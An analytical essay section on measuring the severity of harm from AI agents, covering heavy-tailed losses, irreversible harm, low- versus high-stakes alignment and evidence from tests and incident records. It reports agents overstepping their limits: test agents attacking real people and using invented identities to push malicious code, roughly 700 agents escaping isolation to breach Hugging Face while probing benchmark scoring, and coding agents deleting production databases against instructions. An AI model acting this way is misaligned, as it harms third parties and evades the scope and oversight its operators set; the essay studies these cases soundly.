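With a heavy tail, mean severity is hard to measure even when accidents are common. A test with 100 harmful events has a 37% chance of including none from the worst 1%. In that case, the measured mean will be about 54% of the true mean under an index of 1.2, and 96% under an index of 3. To cut the error by a factor of ten, testers need about a million times as many events under an index of 1.2, and about 100 times as many under an index of 3.

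Pooling many losses also gives less protection when the tail is heavy. If an insurer covers a million times as many independent losses, the typical error in its forecast, relative to the total, falls by a factor of 1,000 when the tail index is 3 but only 10 when it is 1.2. If the index is 1 or less, the mean is infinite and pooling doesn't help at all. Trout and colleagues warn that if tails are heavy enough, each new policy can add more catastrophic risk than its premium can cover.

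In practice, severity has a ceiling, because an agent can't destroy more than it can reach. The ceiling makes the mean finite, but the mean may depend heavily on where the ceiling is. With an index of 1, every tenfold range of severity contributes the same amount of harm. If severities run from 1 to 1 million, a test in which no accident exceeded 1,000 would miss half the harm per event. Lowering the ceiling, for example by restricting an agent's permissions, can therefore reduce expected harm by an amount that a test cannot measure.

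CVaR doesn't solve this problem. If the mean is infinite, CVaR is infinite too, and when both are finite, CVaR is usually harder to estimate. Still, reporting it next to the mean is useful as a warning. If the CVaR of the worst 1% of events is 46 times the mean, nearly half of the mean comes from that 1%.

### Harm that ends or cannot be undone

The sum over episodes is accurate only if the agent keeps running and can do the same harm again. If a firm has one production database and an agent has a one in 10,000 chance of deleting it in each episode, the formula $Np$ gives five expected deletions over 50,000 planned episodes. But if the first deletion closes the firm, no more can follow, so the relevant figure is the chance of at least one deletion, which is 99.3%.

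If losing the database costs $L$, the expected harm is about $L$, not $5L$. The formula overstates the number of losses, but it also makes them look like a recurring expense that the firm could pay five times, and it omits whatever the firm would have earned later. A defender of mean severity can rightly add those lost earnings to $L$, but testers can't then determine $L$ from a test episode because it depends on the firm's future.

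Nagaraj and Lee write severity as the damage reduced by the chance of reversing it:

$$\text{severity} = \text{damage} \times \bigl(1 - P(\text{detected in time}) \times P(\text{repaired once detected})\bigr).$$

Suppose deleting a database does damage of 1,000, someone notices within the 48-hour delay 90% of the time, and 95% of the resulting attempts to recover it work. The expected severity is then 1,000 × (1 − 0.855) = 145. For a leaked medical file, the chance of repair is close to zero, because early detection may stop further leaks but can't make the file private again.

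They conclude that, for irreversible harm, operators have to remove the agent's ability to do the damage or reduce the share of agents exposed to the same cause. Their proof assumes that review can't intercept the action in time, so it doesn't apply where a monitor can block a command before it runs. They also argue that money can't serve as a buffer against such harm. A company can't buy back leaked data, but compensation can make up for some of the consequences.

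The mean becomes inadequate when an irreversible loss also changes what can happen next, or is too severe for anyone to learn from it and try again. Irreversibility alone doesn't make the mean the wrong measure. Wasted working time is irreversible, for example, and adding it up across episodes is reasonable.

### Low and high stakes

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano formalized a similar idea in *low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions. They care only about its average behavior over periods much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. Christiano calls the other half of the problem "handling catastrophes". *Low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of notes on his distinction, calls it "high stakes".

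Good average behavior is enough in the low-stakes case because developers can correct mistakes after they happen. The system may handle an unfamiliar kind of input badly until developers train it on such inputs, but no single decision can do much harm, so the total harm in the meantime is small. Developers therefore don't have to find every dangerous input before deployment.

In his formal definition, $L$ is the most that any one decision can cost and $w$ is the number of decisions the system makes before developers can train it on the results of the first. The goal over $N$ decisions is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that does what people want, within a constant multiple of

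$$L\,w\sqrt{N}.$$

Since $\sqrt N$ grows more slowly than $N$, the average loss per decision approaches zero as $N$ grows. Christiano points out that the bound is useful only if $Lw$, the harm that can occur before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

Suppose one decision can do harm of 1,000 and developers need 10,000 decisions to respond. Ignoring the constant, the bound on total loss is $1{,}000 \times 10{,}000 \times \sqrt N$. Total loss can never exceed $1{,}000 \times N$, so the bound is useful only once $N$ exceeds $10{,}000^2$, or 100 million decisions. After 10 billion decisions, it limits the average loss to 100 per decision. If developers could respond after 100 decisions, the bound would become useful after only 10,000.

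Running more copies of an agent therefore makes the total more predictable if errors are independent. But the copies also make more decisions before anyone can correct a new fault, so a shared cause can do more damage. Losing 100,000 databases in an hour would be a serious event for a cloud company, even if losing one is minor. A pause button or a limit on how many agents can make the same change at once would reduce this damage without improving the model.

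Christiano's bound is a goal that hasn't been established for today's systems. The standard proof requires convexity, a mathematical condition that neural network training doesn't meet, and his reasons for expecting a similar result are heuristic. He also warns that low-stakes situations can be dangerous if people can't tell what the system is doing. Conditions could then deteriorate through thousands of small decisions, each too minor or too obscure for anyone to object to. An average is therefore a good guide only if the people scoring the episodes recognize the harm.

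### Risk aversion

Some operators prefer a predictable loss to a gamble with the same average. A small firm might reasonably choose an agent that does harm of 12 in every episode over agent B, which averages 10 but could delete the firm's only database. People who buy insurance show the same preference, since premiums usually exceed the expected loss. The firm would choose the steadier agent if it compared the two by CVaR, but not if it compared only their means.

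A defender of expected value can reply that choosing the steadier agent does more harm in total. Over a million independent episodes, B does about 10 million units of harm and the steadier agent does 12 million. At five minutes per unit, the extra 2 million units would take about 80 years of full-time work to repair. Dividing that work among many people does not reduce it. For a developer or a government concerned with everyone affected, the total is nearly certain with either agent, so choosing the steadier one avoids little risk.

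Insurance may also solve the small firm's problem better than a steadier agent would. If accidents are independent, an insurer can pool many firms and charge each one roughly its expected loss plus costs. The firms can then use B, the agent that does less harm overall. If losing a whole company is worse than many small losses combined, testers can assign that loss a higher severity and keep using the mean.

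CVaR is also a crude way to express risk aversion because it ignores harm outside the worst share of episodes. If half of C's episodes became harmless, its total harm would fall by half, but its CVaR of the worst 10% would still be 10.

These replies are convincing for independent accidents that are small compared with the resources of whoever pays for them. They are much weaker when many accidents share a cause, because an insurer then has to compensate thousands of firms at once. Trout and colleagues note that insurers must hold much more capital when losses are more variable, even if the expected loss is the same. This makes coverage more expensive for every customer, including one who cares only about averages. Trout and colleagues also expect private insurers to provide almost no coverage for catastrophes above about $50 billion.

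When failures share a cause, adding up severities from isolated test episodes also gives too low a total. Restoring one database may take a specialist a day. If 100,000 firms lose theirs on the same morning, most will wait much longer, and each loss will do more harm than it would have done alone. Trout and colleagues suggest that an AI disaster with direct damage of about $100 billion could cost the American economy several trillion dollars if insurers withdrew coverage and companies stopped adopting AI. As Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* notes, this is a scenario, not a forecast, and insurers have an interest in the demand for insurance.

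A defender of expected value can accept this point and score the harm of whole years instead of single episodes, including the waiting and the economic damage. Both sides would then use the same distribution of yearly harm. Someone who was still risk-averse would give extra weight to the worst years, even after counting all their consequences. More testing can show how likely those years are, but it can't settle how much average harm people should accept to avoid them.

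## How harm was distributed in tests and incidents

The usual argument for tail measures depends on a few severe episodes causing most of the harm. To check this, an analyst needs a count of all episodes, including the harmless ones, and a severity rating for each on a common scale. The Princeton study has both, but its severity scale is compressed and its agents had little opportunity to do serious damage. Real incidents involve higher stakes, but records of them usually leave out the harmless episodes.

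### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave seven models hacking challenges on simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, some of the agents took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations on the internet.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Actions |
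|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

If the runs were independent, a gap as large as the one between Mythos and Sol would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But one agent left accounts and instructions online for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them, so some of the nine Mythos runs may have gone wrong because an earlier one did. Others probably went wrong on their own, since iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that four Mythos runs independently used the same technique to connect their attack tools to the internet.

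In the most serious case, a Mythos agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, using invented identities to pressure its maintainer. A timeline reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows this going on for about 34 hours. Each of the other eight Mythos runs had at least one unsanctioned action, so this run can't account for more than nine of the 19. It was clearly the worst of the ten runs, but counting actions would make it look like less than half of the problem.

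The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. If testers score only the harm that occurred, all 122 runs get a severity of about zero. If they also score near misses, they have to estimate how likely the attempt was to succeed. Suppose the malicious code would have done harm of 1,000, and each of the other 18 actions did harm of 1. If such an attempt succeeds one time in ten, its expected harm is 100, or 85% of the total. If it succeeds one time in 1,000, its share is about 5%. One refusal isn't enough to establish the rate, but AISI says that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance, which suggests that one in ten is closer than one in 1,000.

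The 8% is also weak evidence about ordinary use. To measure the models' full abilities, AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not told the agents to avoid targeting people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it had to go out of scope to solve the challenge, although agents also misbehaved in runs without this mistake. Willison found the attacks entirely unsurprising under these conditions. iTnews reports that AISI has since scanned about 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behavior. A rate from that scan would be better evidence about AISI's tests in general than the 122 runs that prompted it.

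### Nearly a million tool calls

The largest sample of ordinary use comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls, the individual commands that agents send to their tools, from the traffic of customers who build on its models. Claude used the context of each call to score its risk from 1 (no consequences if something went wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm).

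About 0.8% of the calls, or 8,000 in the sample, appeared to be irreversible. About 80% of all calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. People seemed to be involved in 67% of calls on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest.

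These figures are reassuring about the typical action, but they don't measure harm. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which is usually what the business wanted. Conversely, an agent can do expensive damage that someone later reverses.

The risk scores don't show the worst cases either, because Anthropic grouped similar calls and published average scores for examples of these groups. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, and deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6. An average of 3.6 could describe a thousand moderately risky deployments, or many safe ones and a few that could have brought down a hospital's website. To protect privacy, Anthropic also left out groups with too few calls or customers, so the rarest uses are missing. The highest average among the examples was 6.0, for a group involving hidden ways to steal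 access keys. Anthropic believes that many such calls were security tests.

A tool call is also much smaller than an episode. Suppose each episode consists of 50 calls, and 0.8% of all calls are irreversible. The share of episodes with at least one irreversible call could be anywhere from 0.8%, if those calls fill whole episodes, to 40%, if no episode has more than one. Anthropic can't tell how irreversible calls are distributed across its customers' agents' sessions because it can't reliably link the calls into sessions.

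### Seven hundred agents and one breach

It is hard to say how much harm each episode did in the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a hacking benchmark with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate through a shared software repository. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked.

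Of the 1,200 agents that communicated, about 700 (58%) attacked. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the attackers were at most 3.5% of the total. If agents had failed independently at that rate, about 42 of any 1,200 would have attacked.

These agents were not a random sample, however. Most of those that looked for a way to cheat had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, a fault the benchmark's makers had not noticed. The agents therefore had a shared reason to cheat before they had any contact with each other. Contact then made things worse. Some agents risked their own tasks on experiments to get information for the group, and together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Testing the same agents in full isolation would not have revealed this part of the danger.

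Suppose the breach did harm of 7,000. If testers divide this equally among 700 agents, each episode has a severity of 10, and the attackers look like agent C. If testers instead assign all the harm to the agent that took the decisive step, one episode has a severity of 7,000 and the other 699 look harmless. The total and the mean severity are the same in both cases, but the worst-episode severity differs by a factor of 700. So whether "a few severe episodes" caused the harm depends partly on how testers assign it. Testers would do better to treat the whole breach as one event and ask how often such events occur.

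METR's counts are approximate. Its investigators had to use AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyze over a thousand very long transcripts, and the data left out a small part of the activity. But these problems are very unlikely to change the conclusion that the 700 attackers were not independent failures.

### What incident lists leave out

The PocketOS deletion had a well-known precedent. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his production database after he told it not to make changes. As at PocketOS, the data turned out to be recoverable.

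Two deletions in nine months don't give a rate, because nobody has published how many coding agents with similar access ran over that period without deleting anything. The two cases also don't show what share of the harm from coding agents comes from such deletions, because people report a lost database far more often than five wasted minutes.

Suppose agents cause a million accidents of severity 1 and 100 of severity 1,000, so that the severe ones make up 9% of the harm. If one in 10,000 minor accidents and half of the severe ones become public, a list of public incidents will contain 100 minor accidents and 50 severe ones, and the severe ones will make up 99.8% of the recorded harm. An analyst who fitted a curve to the list would conclude that rare disasters dominate, although minor accidents do ten times as much total harm as severe ones.

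Lists also differ in what they count as one incident. The AI Incident Database records the whole AISI case as a single entry, *Incident 1633*. The entry's summary includes the 19 actions but not the 122 runs, and there is no severity score. If a similar case has the same causes, harms and AI system as an earlier one, the database files it as a "variant" under the first. This keeps the list readable, but counting entries will underestimate how often familiar failures recur.

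The number of news reports about an incident is no substitute for a severity score. In the AI Incident Database, a case in which a robot killed a worker at a Volkswagen plant and a case of defamation through autocomplete suggestions both have 27 reports.

Trout and colleagues see signs in the public record that the largest losses are growing. The best-known case in 2022 was an Air Canada chatbot that had invented a refund policy. For 2026 they expect larger losses, citing a growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits. This shows that the stakes have risen, but it is weak evidence that the distribution of losses has become heavier-tailed. By their index, incidents roughly quadrupled in two years, and more incidents tend to produce a larger maximum even if the distribution stays the same. If severities follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.2, for example, four times as many incidents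 make the typical largest one about three times as severe. Trout and colleagues say only that losses "could become heavy-tailed" if developers and operators make little effort to control extreme risks.

### Curves fitted to losses

Insurers have better data on computer failures in general. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for losses with a common cause. They found more than 150 events with at least two victims, including the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024. Insurance limits and deductibles hide an event's true cost, so they measured its size by the number of organizations that filed a claim, adjusted for the number of claims in each year's data.

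A power law with an exponent of 1.74 fits the probability density of these sizes. The chance of exceeding a given size therefore falls with an exponent one lower, 0.74, which is the index $b$ of the Pareto distribution. Events at least ten times as large are about 5.5 times rarer.

With an index below 1, at which the mean is infinite, the largest event also dominates the total. If $T$ is the total size of many such events and $s_{\max}$ the size of the largest,

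$$E\left[\frac{T}{s_{\max}}\right] \to \frac{1}{1-b}.$$

For $b = 0.74$, the total is on average only about 3.8 times the largest event, even with thousands of events. The number of organizations limits the size of a real event, but if the fit is right, a few large events still account for most of the victims in this kind of loss.

The evidence for the power law is not strong. It passed a standard test, but a lognormal distribution and a power law with a cutoff fitted slightly, though not significantly, better on average. Extreme events are rarer under both of these than under the pure power law, which Henderson and colleagues chose partly because they wanted a worst-case estimate.

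They then refitted the curve to 10,000 random resamples of the data and extrapolated. Across these fits, the average wait for an event 100 times as large as the largest in their data was 206 years, with a standard deviation of 621 years. Even this average makes the event look too rare, because they averaged waiting times instead of yearly probabilities. If half of the fits implied a wait of 10 years and half a wait of 400, the average wait would be 205 years, but the average yearly probability would be about 5%, or one event in 20 years.

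The historical record gives a similar reason to doubt the fit. The fit predicts an event ten times as large as the largest one about every 28 years, but the group itself counts nine such events since 1998, measured by economic loss. The group replies that most of the losses in that record came before 2005, and that victims and dollars don't correspond exactly. Both points are fair, but they also show that five years of claims can establish little about a century. The claims also end in 2024, so they mostly predate the wide use of agents.

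Losses from attacks on decentralized finance (programs that hold and lend cryptocurrency without a bank) also seem highly concentrated. In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026), fewer than 50 incidents account for about 80% of the losses that an emergency intervention might have reduced. The paper fits a power law with an exponent of about 1.33 and takes a test result of p < 0.001 as confirmation. But in the usual form of this test, a small p-value is evidence against the fitted curve. Henderson and colleagues, for comparison, obtained a p-value of 0.524. The finding that losses are concentrated doesn't depend on the curve, but any forecast of larger losses would.

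These studies measure theft and damage to computer systems, whoever or whatever caused them. They make it plausible that agents with access to the same systems will also cause a few very large losses. They can't show how those losses compare with agents' everyday mistakes, which mostly don't appear in insurers' records or crime statistics.

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) compared the severity of language models' factual errors. Language models graded the answers of 21 open-weight models from 0 for a correct answer to 4 for a confident invention. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both gave wrong answers to 58.6% of the questions, but the tails of their severity distributions were quite different. In the upper part of the scale, errors became about 4.5 times rarer with each additional point of severity for DeepSeek and 13 times rarer for Ministral.

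It is less certain how common such differences are. Wang reports 85 pairs of models with similar error rates but clearly different tails when people did the grading, and 31 when language models did. The higher figure is hard to accept because Wang gives it as 85 out of 210, but people graded only 519 answers from 15 models, which form 105 pairs. The ranking of the models' tails also changed almost completely when the scale was reduced from nine levels to five.

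Wang's most useful result for testers came from using errors on easy questions to forecast the number of severe errors on hard ones. The forecast was within a factor of 1.5 for only four of the 21 models and too low for the other 17, because hard questions made errors of every severity more common. Agents may well show the same pattern, in which case a test made up of easy tasks would underestimate severe harm even if the curve had the right shape.

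*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) proposes that analysts who have no data on AI losses start from a distribution known for a similar non-AI system, such as older warehouse machinery. They then add a small probability $\varepsilon$ of an extreme failure drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. Experts can choose both $\varepsilon$ and how heavy the tail is.

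This is a reasonable way to plan for a new risk, but it can't test whether severe failures account for most of the expected harm. Until there is enough data on real losses, the answer depends on the experts' guess. Suppose ordinary operation does harm of 1 on average and $\varepsilon$ is one in 1,000. If the experts believe that an extreme failure does harm of 100 on average, such failures make up 9% of expected harm. If they believe it does harm of 10,000, the share is 91%.

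### How common severe accidents would have to be

To tell whether severe accidents make up most of the harm, we would need to know how often they happen. As a rough example, suppose an agent wastes five minutes of someone's time, a harm of severity 1, in 1% of episodes. Over a million episodes, that adds up to 10,000 units of harm, the same as ten destroyed databases of severity 1,000 each. In this example, severe accidents would make up most of the harm only if they happened more than once in 100,000 episodes.

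By the rule of three, it would take about 300,000 episodes without such an accident to show that the rate is below one in 100,000. AISI's 122 runs, or the 955 per model in the Princeton study, are far too few. Deployment records could be large enough. Anthropic can follow whole sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, and has already analyzed 500,000 of them to see how often Claude stopped to ask a question and how often users interrupted it. If Anthropic graded as many sessions for damage, it could tell whether severe accidents are much more or much less common than one in 100,000. It would also have to ask users what happened afterwards, because they may not discover a missing database until long after the session ends.
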